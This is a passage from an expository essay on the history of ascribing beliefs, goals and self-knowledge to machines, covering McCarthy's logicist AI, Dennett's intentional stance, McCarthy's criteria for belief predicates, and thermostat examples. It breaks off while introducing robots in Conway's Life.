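# Ascribing beliefs, intentions and introspection to machines: from logic-based AI to language models

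## Logic-based AI and the idea of ascribing beliefs to machines, 1959–1971

To ascribe a mental state to a machine is to say that it believes, wants, knows or intends something. People do this casually, as when a chess player says that the computer wants his bishop, or an office worker says that the printer thinks it has no paper. John McCarthy (1927–2011), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made such statements a subject of research. From 1959, he and others in the same tradition asked when these statements are correct, and what they convey that a description of the machine's wiring or program does not. They also asked which sentences about itself a robot must hold in memory, since to act sensibly it will sometimes have to reason about where it is, what it is trying to do and what it has yet to find out. Large language models have since provided new cases for both questions,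 because they produce fluent statements about their own beliefs and intentions that no programmer wrote.

The questions grew out of logicist AI, the programme of building machines that store knowledge as sentences of formal logic and infer from them what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* connect the name with what Alonzo Church called the logistic method, here applied to reasoning in any domain. It has little to do with the logicism of Frege and Russell, who wanted to found mathematics on logic. McCarthy applied the method to common sense, the practical reasoning people use to plan trips and guess what their neighbours want. The method is far from universal in AI. The encyclopedia's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) observes that systems produced by machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic.

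### Some logical vocabulary

A predicate stands for a property or a relation. McCarthy used `at(x, y)` for "x is at y". Replacing both variables with names gives a sentence, such as `at(car, home)`, which is true or false. The formula `at(x, home)` is not yet a sentence, because x is unspecified. Adding a quantifier can turn it into one, such as `∃x at(x, home)`, which means that something is at home. An inference rule permits deriving one sentence from others. The best known is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

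In first-order logic the quantifiers range over things. The sentence `∀x ∀y ∀z (at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z))` means that whenever one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third. Second-order logic adds variables for properties and relations. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) is the principle of mathematical induction:

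`∀X ([X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y+1))] → ∀y X(y))`

By the principle of mathematical induction, if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every natural number has it. The principle applies to every property, which no first-order sentence can express but second-order logic can. McCarthy later needed second-order logic for belief because he wanted to state conditions on a machine's beliefs as a whole.

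### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program intended to learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but McCarthy saw no way for it to discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition, a strategic idea in checkers. He reasoned that to discover an abstraction, a machine must be able to represent it, and the only way he knew to represent abstractions was in language. So the first step was a program that could take in a statement and use it.

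Earlier programs had also manipulated logical formulas. The Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Shaw and Simon proved theorems, but its methods for finding proofs were written in ordinary program code. McCarthy wanted to write the methods in the logical language too, as far as possible. A user could then improve the program's behaviour by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. He defined a program as having common sense if it drew for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it knew and what people told it.

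The program was to run in a cycle. A deduction routine takes a list of premises and derives conclusions. Some conclusions are declarative and join the stock of sentences; others are imperative, and the program obeys them. McCarthy's example is a person who sits at a desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The facts about the case are these:

```
at(I, desk)          at(home, county)
at(desk, home)       at(airport, county)
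at(car, home)        walkable(home)
want(at(I, airport)) drivable(county)
```

Under one general rule, someone at one place can walk to another if both are in the same walkable region. A similar rule for driving also requires the car to be at the starting point and "I" to be at the car. A third rule gives the effect of going: `did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)`, where z is the means of travel. The predicate `canachult(x, y, z)`, short for "can achieve ultimately", means that when x holds, one can do y and so bring about a situation where z holds.

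From the desk the program deduces that it can walk to the car, and that having walked there it will be at the car. It deduces that from the car it can drive to the airport, and that it will then be at the airport. It joins the two steps into one plan leading from `at(I, desk)` to `at(I, airport)`. The last premise turns the plan into behaviour:

`x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)`

The machine's rule is to do y if x holds, w is wanted, and the program "first y, then z" leads from x to w. It uses this rule to derive `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, and then starts walking from the desk to the car.

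Five of McCarthy's seventeen premises contain the term "I". One of them, `want(at(I, airport))`, states a goal, without which the final rule could not be applied. McCarthy expected most of the premises to be in memory already, except the goal itself and `at(I, desk)`, which a routine for answering the question "where am I" would supply. A stored rule would call that routine whenever the machine wanted to be somewhere. Another routine would inspect the list holding the current goal and record observations about it, such as that its only statement has the form of a want. McCarthy gave that observation in English because he had no formalism for it yet.

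The design therefore included sentences about the self from the beginning, but only in a limited form. It has no predicate for believing or knowing, and the machine looks up its location without ever storing a sentence stating that it does not know where it is. `want` also has no place for the one who wants. "I" occurs inside the thing wanted, and the notation cannot express that somebody else wants to be at the airport.

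The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the first criticism in the discussion printed with the paper. He assigned it to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and attacked the premise that `at` is transitive. If being at something means being in its immediate neighbourhood, he argued, a chain of such steps would put everything next to everything else. One can repair this axiom, for example by distinguishing "next to" from "inside", but the need for the repair shows how hard it is to find general sentences that are true and also capture what people mean by "at". Inference was also a problem. McCarthy (1990) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* that programs reasoning by general logical deduction commonly generated many useless conclusions before they reached the one they needed. Thirty years on, he still considered the Advice Taker ambitious and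 far from immediately realisable.

### Situations, fluents and two kinds of adequacy

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes expanded the programme in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The paper drew heavily on philosophers; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 35 of the 58 works in its bibliography are in philosophical logic. McCarthy and Hayes called an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs it, and can carry out the tasks its goals demand and its physical abilities permit. Their definition required the model to include an understanding of the entity's own goals and other mental processes, which the airport example had contained almost in passing.

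McCarthy and Hayes contributed a formal way to describe change. The sentence `at(I, desk)` is true before I walk from the desk to the car and false afterwards. They introduced situations, each a complete state of the world at an instant, and fluents, which are functions that take a value in each situation. A propositional fluent, such as being at the desk, has the value true or false, and `at(I, desk, s)` means that I am at the desk in situation s. An event e that occurs in s produces a new situation, `s' = result(e, s)`, so a machine can store both that it is at the desk in s and that it will be at the car in `result(walk, s)`, without contradiction. Simultaneous events fit badly into this scheme, and McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called them the most difficult unsolved problem of its kind.

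Because a robot knows only some of the facts about any situation, McCarthy and Hayes distinguished two standards for a language. A metaphysically adequate representation can express the complete facts, whether or not anybody can learn them. McCarthy's example is Laplace's universe, described by the position and velocity of every particle. An epistemologically adequate representation can express the information that a person or machine actually has in its situation. McCarthy (1979) illustrated the difference with a cup of coffee in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. A robot with a television camera can find out that there is hot coffee in the cup, but it could not record that fact if it could describe fluids only by the positions and velocities of their molecules. Even the equations of fluid dynamics would require the density, velocity, temperature and pressure at every point, which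 the camera does not provide.

In 1977 McCarthy turned this into a more precise test. He described a robot that stores its inputs as sentences in memory, adds further sentences only by deduction, and emits output X whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears there. The robot starts with a theory of its surroundings. If no program, however fast, could reach the goal through the deductions the theory allows, the theory is epistemologically inadequate. If such a program exists but none runs at a reasonable speed, the theory is only heuristically inadequate. McCarthy believed that most AI formalisms of the time were epistemologically inadequate for general intelligence because they would not achieve enough of the goals that require it, at any speed.

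A shopper does not know the state of a store clerk's brain, but does know that the clerk will take money for goods and object if someone walks out without paying. Users of machines are in much the same position. An engineer may have the full listing of a program and still be unable to observe its state at a given moment, but she can easily describe what she does observe in words such as "it believes the job has finished". *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* argues that an epistemologically adequate account of machines, especially future intelligent ones, needs mental concepts. This claim is about what observers can know and say, and does not require the machine to have any inner life.

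### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Dennett (1971) reached a similar position by a different argument in *Intentional Systems*. He asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

From the design stance, the player predicts what the program will do by following its instructions and assuming that every part works as intended. From the physical stance, he ignores function and applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual state, tracing the input energies through the circuits to the printed output. That would work in principle, but a whole game involves too many variables for it to be practical. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it is not plugged in. In a *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for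 AI* (1988), McCarthy explained the same contrast with an alarm clock. The design stance requires only knowing how to set and read the clock, whether it has gears or a quartz crystal inside.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance. A player taking this stance credits the computer with certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information about the board, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it. The prediction fails if the program's design has a weakness or if the player is too poor at chess to find the best move himself. Dennett defended the stance on the grounds that it nonetheless worked, with some regularity, where no other method was manageable.

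Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether one speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can adopt all three in turn, as the computer's opponent, redesigner and repairman. Someone who makes an intentional prediction assumes that the system is well designed for its goals, but assumes nothing about how it is designed. Dennett therefore held that a successful prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular account of the system's internal workings.

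McCarthy found Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities very similar to his own, but recorded two differences in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. First, Dennett had defended ascribing such qualities to machines in general, while McCarthy wanted criteria for ascribing a particular quality to a particular machine. He spent the later 1970s drawing up such criteria for belief. Second, McCarthy thought Dennett credited the chess programs with too much. Dennett had imagined an opponent wondering whether the computer has information about the relative powers of knights and bishops, or about the opponent's own weakness for exchanging one for the other. According to McCarthy, the programs' beliefs almost always concerned particular positions. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn and that White may be able to cramp him by putting pressure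 on it.

McCarthy held that chess programs owed many of their weaknesses to a lack of general beliefs. If so, a mistaken ascription of beliefs can show up in a program's play, and an observer who assumes that the program is simply rational will not foresee where it will fail. Dennett could accept this, since he expected players to lower their estimate of a machine's rationality as they discovered its flaws, but he did not offer a procedure for deciding which beliefs to stop ascribing to it.

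### External ascription and explicit self-knowledge

McCarthy also objected to what Dennett wrote about logic. If a mouse sees a cat to its left, anyone who predicts that the mouse will go right credits it with two beliefs, that there is a cat to the left and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and with the ability to combine them. Dennett held that, within limits, the predictor may say either that the mouse believes in modus ponens or that it just follows the rule, because the predictions are the same. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* distinguishes the two, arguing that a system can believe a law of logic only if it has a language in which it can form sentences about sentences. Many problem-solving programs of the 1970s used modus ponens but could not reason about their own ability to use a new fact.

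An external ascription is an observer's description of a machine's mental states, whether or not the machine stores any such sentence. Explicit self-knowledge consists of sentences about its own mental state that a machine stores and uses in its reasoning. In the simplest case of ascription without storage, an observer may say that McCarthy's thermostat believes the room is too cold. The words and grammar are the observer's, and the thermostat has no belief about its belief. In 1990 McCarthy placed such machines at the first of four levels in the use of logic, where all the beliefs are implicit in the machine's state. At the second level, a program keeps sentences in memory but draws conclusions from them by special-purpose rules. At the third, it reasons by logical deduction over facts that hold only in its own narrow domain. The fourth, which he still called a goal, would be a store of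 general facts about the world that any program could use.

A program can reach the second or third level without any self-knowledge, since its sentences may all be about bacteria or airline schedules. Self-knowledge requires a term such as "I" and predicates such as "believes" and "wants" that apply to it. The program must also use the sentences it stores. Dennett illustrated the difference between storing and using information with a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. He has the information on his shelves, but not in the sense in which a chess program must have the information it uses to choose a move. In the Advice Taker, `want(at(I, airport))` meets this requirement because a rule takes it as a premise and an action follows.

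When a program stores its beliefs as sentences, an observer can compare the beliefs ascribed to it with the stored ones. McCarthy hoped that, under a good general definition of belief, such a program would count as believing the sentences its designers had built in. He admitted that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set qualified equally well. A thermostat, or any other machine whose beliefs are implicit in its state, has no such list, so the observer needs another way to tell good ascriptions from bad ones.

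## McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs, 1976–1979

McCarthy proposed criteria for ascribing mental qualities to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, which he drafted in 1976 and published in 1979. He held that ascribing a belief, a want or another mental quality to a machine is legitimate when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the ascription useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve the machine.

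An ascription can be legitimate but of little use. McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, although people can understand thermostats without saying so. He found ascription most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. He doubted that mental terms are ever logically necessary, even for describing people, but thought that they, or terms with the same structure, may be needed to state reasonably briefly what people know about a machine.

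### One quality at a time

One of McCarthy's examples is a person who complains that a reservation system knows they want a seat to Boston and can give them one, but won't. The complaint ascribes knowledge, an ability and a refusal to the system, and any of these may be wrong while the others are right. McCarthy therefore treated mental qualities separately rather than as a single concept of mind. He wrote that the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds" and that the few qualities one could legitimately ascribe to them differed from machine to machine.

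In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, an article he drafted for *Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) explained why he did not define what it takes to have a mind and then check which machines qualify. If the definition included most qualities of the human mind, no machine of the time would qualify and the inquiry would end there. People would then be unable to use their intuitive psychology to deal with machines. For a similar reason, he declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

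This made him willing to ascribe some mental qualities to simple machines, but he wanted conservative criteria for each quality. *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), another draft of the popular article, limits ascription to the mental qualities that a machine's structure and behaviour warrant. A thermostat may believe that the room is too cold, but nothing about it justifies ascribing to it the belief that it is a thermostat.

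In the same draft, McCarthy compares machines with dogs. The statement "the dog wants to go out" is useful because it is connected with what the dog has done, what it may do next and the state of its nervous system, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar statements about people. It is not shorthand for a report of what the dog did, since there are many ways to tell that a dog wants to go out. Nor does the speaker use it to predict one specific action or to describe the dog's nervous system, about which he probably knows nothing. He also need not assume that the dog can think "I want to go out", or even that it knows it is a dog.

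### Six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program with a known listing

McCarthy asked how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, and why anyone would want to. This was the converse of the question philosophers had asked, which was how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones. He tested his position on a hard case, a program whose complete listing is available. The listing determines how the program will behave in any environment, and one can discover that behavior by simulating the program and the environment together, without any concept of belief.

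McCarthy nevertheless gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to such a program. The first is that a listing does not reveal the program's state at a given moment. A clerk using a reservation program cannot read the computer's memory, but she may have good evidence that the program believes the noon flight is full. The second is that a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or the observer may not know the environment's initial conditions and laws. But the clerk can work out without a computer that a program with this belief will refuse to sell her a seat.

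Third, statements about beliefs are more general than simulations. Each simulation covers one case, whereas the statement that the program never sells a seat on a flight it believes to be full covers indefinitely many. Fourth, beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the code. Fifth, they are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough code to find out how the program represents that belief and what caused it. Sixth, the difference between two programs may be best described as a difference in beliefs, as when a new version knows about connecting flights and the old one did not. McCarthy seems to have added this reason late, because a draft of December 1976 lists only the first five.

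McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological, because they come from limits on what observers can find out, calculate and generalise. Only the fifth also depends on the program's origin, because it applies only if somebody designed the program with beliefs and goals in mind.

McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to how engineers describe a computer at several levels. Transistors make up logical elements, which carry out machine instructions, and a compiler translates a higher-level language into those instructions. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the values of the higher-level variables determine what the program will do. Mental descriptions are never complete in this way. An observer cannot fully predict behaviour from beliefs and goals, even when the underlying machinery is deterministic, so a test for good ascriptions cannot require perfect prediction.

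Programs, too, will need to ascribe mental qualities. In McCarthy's example, a program that plans trips must ascribe knowledge to travel agents and to the airlines' computers, and perhaps a passive form of knowledge to books. The better the program can interpret the information it gets from these sources, the less it has to know about how they store it.

### Why McCarthy rejected behavioural definitions

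Under a behavioural definition, a system has a quality if it behaves, or is disposed to behave, in a certain way. McCarthy granted that such definitions are cautious, since they postulate no hidden states. He thought them awkward for mental qualities because one quality can prevent another from showing, as when someone thinks a person is thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

McCarthy also asked readers to imagine a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each of its qualities separately in terms of behaviour. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input-output together before he could derive predictions to compare with experiment. McCarthy believed that science had gained more from bold guesses about unobserved structure, combined with a willingness to retract them,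 than from the behaviourist's caution.

Another of McCarthy's arguments concerns definitions by measurement, such as defining length by comparison with a platinum bar. Physicists accept improvements to that procedure. If they meant by "length" only the result of the original procedure, they would reject the improvements as a change of subject, so their concept of length must be more stable than any one definition of it.

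McCarthy considered an argument from design decisive for AI. Programmers build certain mental qualities into a program to get the behaviour they want, but they could have got the same behaviour in other ways, and a program with those qualities sometimes fails to behave as intended. The behaviour therefore cannot define the qualities.

The alternative is a structural definition, which refers to the system's state. For a single machine of known structure, an observer can write one as a belief predicate, `B(s, p)`, which is true when the machine believes sentence p in state s. McCarthy called this a first-order structural definition and described it as ad hoc, since it applies only to that machine. A general definition would have the form `B(W, M, s, p)`, where M is any machine and W is the world around it. It would have to determine what every possible machine believes in each of its states.

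McCarthy did not see how to write such a formula, and he thought it impossible. He gave no proof, but thermostats suggest the difficulty. One thermostat registers the temperature in the bend of a metal strip and another in a number stored in a chip, so a definition that listed such states would need a new clause for each new design. McCarthy hoped that logicians would prove that some second-order definitions cannot be reduced to first-order ones. He conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that these concepts need second-order definitions. For example, the philosopher Donald Davidson had argued in 1973 that even someone who fully knew the physical structure of an artificial man could not define his mental qualities physically. McCarthy accepted this argument against first-order definitions but did not think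 it applied to second-order ones.

### The second-order definition

McCarthy's solution was to define what makes a belief predicate good. His second-order structural definition of belief is a condition `β(W, M, B)`, which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. It is second-order because B is a predicate, so the condition evaluates a complete assignment of beliefs to states rather than one belief at a time. An assignment is good if it agrees with our ideas of what beliefs the machine would have, even if those beliefs are false.

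An observer who ascribes beliefs from outside chooses the language of the sentences p that express them. An observer writing in English can discuss the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats, and could express those beliefs in French. McCarthy advised restricting the language to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference that the logician Richard Montague had described in 1963. A sentence stating that the machine does not believe that very sentence would create such a paradox.

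McCarthy's approximate version of β consists of seven criteria: obvious consequences, reasonable change, consistency, rational action, sincere assertion, introspective beliefs and economy. He wrote `Bel(s)` for the set of sentences that the machine believes in state s.

1. `Bel(s)` should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. If a machine believes that a shop closes at six and that it is now seven, it should also believe that the shop is closed. The restriction to obvious consequences matters, because otherwise a machine that believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem.

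2. Beliefs should change in a reasonable way as the state changes. New ones should follow from old ones, logically or at least plausibly, or else enter through the machine's inputs as observations or as communications in some language. The set should not change too rapidly.

3. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. In logic a set of sentences is either consistent or not, but McCarthy expected that observers would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as they do to people. He thought it should be possible to maintain areas of consistency, especially among purely analytic beliefs, which depend only on logic and the meanings of words.

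4. If some of the beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour an observer can explain in this way, the better the predicate.

5. If the machine emits sentences that people can interpret as assertions, these should be among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes a goal that involves lying. Ideally the ascribed goals also explain why the machine communicates what it does.

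6. Sometimes an observer will want to ascribe introspective beliefs, such as the machine's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston, or that it does not know what it wants.

7. A predicate should be economical. It should ascribe as few beliefs as possible, and these should change as little as possible, provided that it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes. A predicate that fits a whole family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

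Unlike the others, the sixth criterion permits an observer to ascribe a kind of belief but does not specify when a predicate fails. The criteria of rational action and economy constrain each other. An observer can always explain a little more behaviour by adding beliefs, but the economy criterion counts against any addition that explains nothing.

The published paper contains a sharper form of the economy criterion, which McCarthy's draft of May 1976 lacks. Suppose that predicate B′ ascribes every belief that B does, and some others besides:

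`∀s ∀p (B(s, p) → B′(s, p))`, but not conversely.

A belief predicate B is better than another, B′, if B accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B′ accounts for. By this rule, a stone that never changes or acts has no beliefs, because a predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it already accounts for all its behavior.

McCarthy admitted that his criteria were vague, and thought they should stay rather vague, because people apply "belief" to a family of cases. The vagueness would be a problem if very different ascriptions to the same machine all met the criteria well. He thought this unlikely for systems of practical interest, because otherwise we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances. But acquaintances have bodies, needs and usually a language much like ours, so the absence of such ambiguities in their case is only modest evidence about machines.

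### Single beliefs and the analogy with cryptograms

The second-order definition evaluates whole predicates, but people usually want to know whether a machine believes some particular thing. McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes p in state s if all the reasonably good predicates include p in that state:

`M believes p in s if and only if ∀B (β(W, M, B) → B(s, p))`

Suppose two predicates fit an operating system equally well. Both ascribe to it the belief that a certain file exists, but only one ascribes the belief that the file is large. Under the rule, the system believes that the file exists and has no belief about its size. The rule requires that at least one predicate satisfy the definition, which McCarthy pointed out a second-order definition cannot guarantee. If none did, the formula would be true of every sentence, and the machine would count as believing everything.

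More than one predicate may also satisfy a second-order definition, but McCarthy expected that usually only one would. He compared the observer to someone solving a cryptogram, who guesses at the structure of the cipher and parts of the message until the whole text makes sense. The solver never proves that the solution is unique, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. In this analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of encipherment and B to the particular cipher.

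In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) cited Claude Shannon's mathematical work on communication in support of the analogy. Shannon had shown that a second solution is extremely improbable when the key is much shorter than the information in the message. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but some thirty letters of English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. Philosophers had imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in another language. McCarthy replied that such a book was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose.

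McCarthy knew of exceptions, and challenged Dennett to find the second reading of a French sentence, "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter m occurs in it only once and f not at all, so "mort" could equally well be "fort", which makes the prisoner strong instead of dead and changes nothing else. McCarthy thought that most ambiguous interpretations of machines were like this, with only a minor detail left open, or depended on some symmetry in the problem. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one intentional interpretation.

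The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew the opposite conclusion about human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, on his indeterminacy thesis, there can never be one unique, correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Shannon's result does not settle this disagreement, because a cryptographer knows that somebody wrote a message in a human language before enciphering it, while Quine's thesis denies that there is any such original to recover. The calculation also requires the key to be short compared with the message. For a machine, this means the predicate must be simple compared with the behaviour it explains, so the expectation of a unique solution depends heavily on the economy criterion.

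### The thermostat at 20 degrees

McCarthy chose the thermostat as an example partly to provoke people who regarded talk of machine beliefs as intellectually sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. The philosopher John Searle later attacked the example.

The simplest belief predicate, B1, uses only three sentences. The thermostat believes "The room is too cold" at 19 degrees or below, "The room is too hot" at 21 or above, and "The room is OK" in between. McCarthy also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. At 20 degrees, the furnace is on if the room is warming up from 19 and off if it is cooling down from 21. The thermostat is in the same state either way, so B1 ascribes no belief about whether the heat is on.

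A second predicate, B2, separates the actual temperature from the desired one. Under B2, the thermostat in a cold room believes "The room is at 18 degrees" and "The room should be at 20 degrees". A third predicate, B3, adds to B1 the belief, in every state, that Wellington won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy's text mentions Waterloo only as something the thermostat has no opinion about, but adding this belief to the predicate shows which criteria exclude such a belief.

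| Criterion | B1: three sentences | B2: actual and desired temperature | B3: B1 plus Waterloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Nothing to infer | Should include "The room is too cold" at 18 degrees | Should include further beliefs, such as that Napoleon lost |
| Reasonable change | Beliefs come from observation, but may also change when someone turns the dial | One belief follows the room and the other follows the dial | No input could have supplied the belief about Waterloo |
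| Consistency | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Rational action | Explains the switching | Explains the switching and the effect of the dial | Explains no more than B1 |
| Sincere assertion | Does not apply: the thermostat only sends commands | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Introspective beliefs | None | None | None |
| Economy | Best for a working thermostat with a fixed dial | Needs more beliefs, which change more often | Fails: contains B1 and explains nothing further |

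B3 is consistent and never leads to an irrational action, so those criteria alone would not exclude it. It fails the economy criterion, and it fails the reasonable change criterion because the thermostat has no input through which it could have learned about Waterloo. The rule for single beliefs also excludes the belief about Waterloo, since B1 is a good predicate that does not include it.

McCarthy did not think it was clear whether B1 or B2 was better. He wrote that he would ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider possible errors in the thermometer. Suppose the sensor reads three degrees too low while the dial is still at 20. The heat comes on when the room is at 22 degrees, because the sensor reads 19, and goes off at 24, when the sensor reads 21. A thermostat with an accurate sensor and its dial at 23 would switch at the same temperatures.

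In a room at 21.5 degrees, both thermostats turn on the heat, and under B1 both believe that the room is too cold. Under B2, the faulty one believes that the room is at 18.5 degrees and should be at 20, while the other believes that it is at 21.5 and should be at 23. The faulty thermostat has a false belief about the room, so it needs a new sensor. The other's belief about the room is true but its goal is unwelcome, which anyone can correct by turning the dial. The additional beliefs in B2 help distinguish these two faults, which have the same effect on the furnace. They also illustrate McCarthy's case against behavioural definitions, since an observer has to know something about the sensor and the dial to tell the two thermostats apart.

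B1 and B2 do not contradict each other. Under the criterion of obvious consequences, a thermostat that believes the room is at 18 degrees and should be at 20 should also believe that the room is too cold. If both predicates count as good, this is the belief they share. However, the thermostat's behaviour is like a very short cryptogram, which can have more than one solution. An observer could replace "the room" with "the air around the sensor" throughout and explain the switching equally well. McCarthy's argument for a unique solution is weakest in simple cases like this.

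McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to one thermostat brings only a modest intellectual benefit. The benefit is greater for thermostats as a class, because the same three beliefs fit all of them, however they measure and represent the temperature. He did not claim that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the observer supplies those words. He also did not think that a machine has beliefs just because it is complex. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to it.

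McCarthy's popular article takes an example from the instructions for an electric blanket. They warned that if the control is on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and lower the blanket's temperature, making the bed too cold. On a cold window sill it will make the opposite mistake. In both cases the control is working and measures the air around it correctly, but it is wrong about the room. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* concedes that most people could understand a thermostatic control without the word "think", but defends the manufacturer for using it, since it would probably help some customers. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could even have omitted the quotation marks.

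If thermostats were the only machines, McCarthy wrote, nobody would bother with the concept of belief. He kept them in the theory for the same reason mathematicians keep zero and one in the number system, although nobody needs to count a single object. The thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero. The argument supports including the thermostat as a limiting case, provided a single scale runs from thermostats to people, which his critics doubted. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. It allows that a thermostat may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, that is, no beliefs or desires with sentence-like content, but finds it plausible that the thermostat has representations.

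### Finding faults in a heating system and a time-sharing system

McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that signaled a central system to turn the flow of hot water to each area on or off. Another thermostat controlled the furnace and kept the water in a central reservoir at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, the controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

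Under each hypothesis, the repairer would check a different part, either the upstairs sensor, the water sensor or the valve. The mental terms also distinguish a wrong belief from a failed attempt, either of which can overheat the room. McCarthy also used the case to show the limits of ascription. The system couldn't turn off the water, but there was no reason to ascribe to it the knowledge that it couldn't, so it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. The family adapted instead, by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy wrote that the system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked the knowledge or the will. A better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

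McCarthy also considered a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. It can no longer act on any belief, so it does badly on the criterion of rational action. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help someone fix it. If its sensor still responds properly, the repairer can look for the fault between the thermostat and the furnace. McCarthy defended the ascription by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. The observer judges the thermostat partly by what it would do in an intact system.

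Ascribing beliefs to a machine becomes more useful when the person looking for a fault cannot describe the machine physically. In the 1970s, many users shared one computer through a time-sharing system, a large program that divided the machine's time and resources among them. Such systems often ran for years with continual small changes, and the people who corrected them were often not the original authors. Suppose a user complains that the system will not run his program. The system may believe that he does not want to run it, that it has just run, that he has used up his quota or that it requires a resource that is unavailable. McCarthy observed that one can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works internally. For instance, the user might check his remaining quota or resubmit the program with a smaller memory request.

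The programmer who wrote the system might be able to translate "it believes your quota is exhausted" into a statement about the computer's memory. McCarthy added in 1983 that a user normally could not, even if he was a professional system programmer.

The 1983 article also describes an imaginary home climate controller that knows each family member's preferences, detects who is in the room and works out a compromise, with adjustments for social rank. The technical details are in small print in an appendix to the manual, but someone in an uncomfortable room can form useful hypotheses without them. The valve may be stuck, although the controller should then complain. The controller may be keeping the room hot in case Grandpa, whom it considers more important, comes in. It may also have mistaken the person for Grandpa or forgotten what the person likes. A child who could not read the appendix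 would understand these explanations, and could ask someone to tell the controller that Grandpa is not here.

### Robots in Conway's Life

In all these cases the observer lacks information that someone else has or could get. McCarthy's most ambitious example removes that limitation. It is set in Life, a system invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which each cell of an unlimited grid is in state 0 or state 1. At every step, a cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1. A cell in state 1 stays there if two or three of its neighbours are in state 1. All other cells become or remain 0. A horizontal row of three 1s therefore turns into a vertical row. The two end cells each have only one neighbour in state 1 and change to 0, the middle cell has two and stays 1, and the cells above and below the middle cell each have three and change to 1.

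These rules are the complete physics of the Life world. Conway and Bill Gosper showed that some configurations of cells can act as universal computers, able to run any program, and can also reproduce themselves. McCarthy imagined several of these computers, which he called Life robots, studying their world, communicating and pursuing various goals, sometimes together and sometimes in competition. Each robot could know the laws of its world exactly and could also have a record of the world's initial state, if that state was finite. It would then have everything Laplace wanted for predicting the future.

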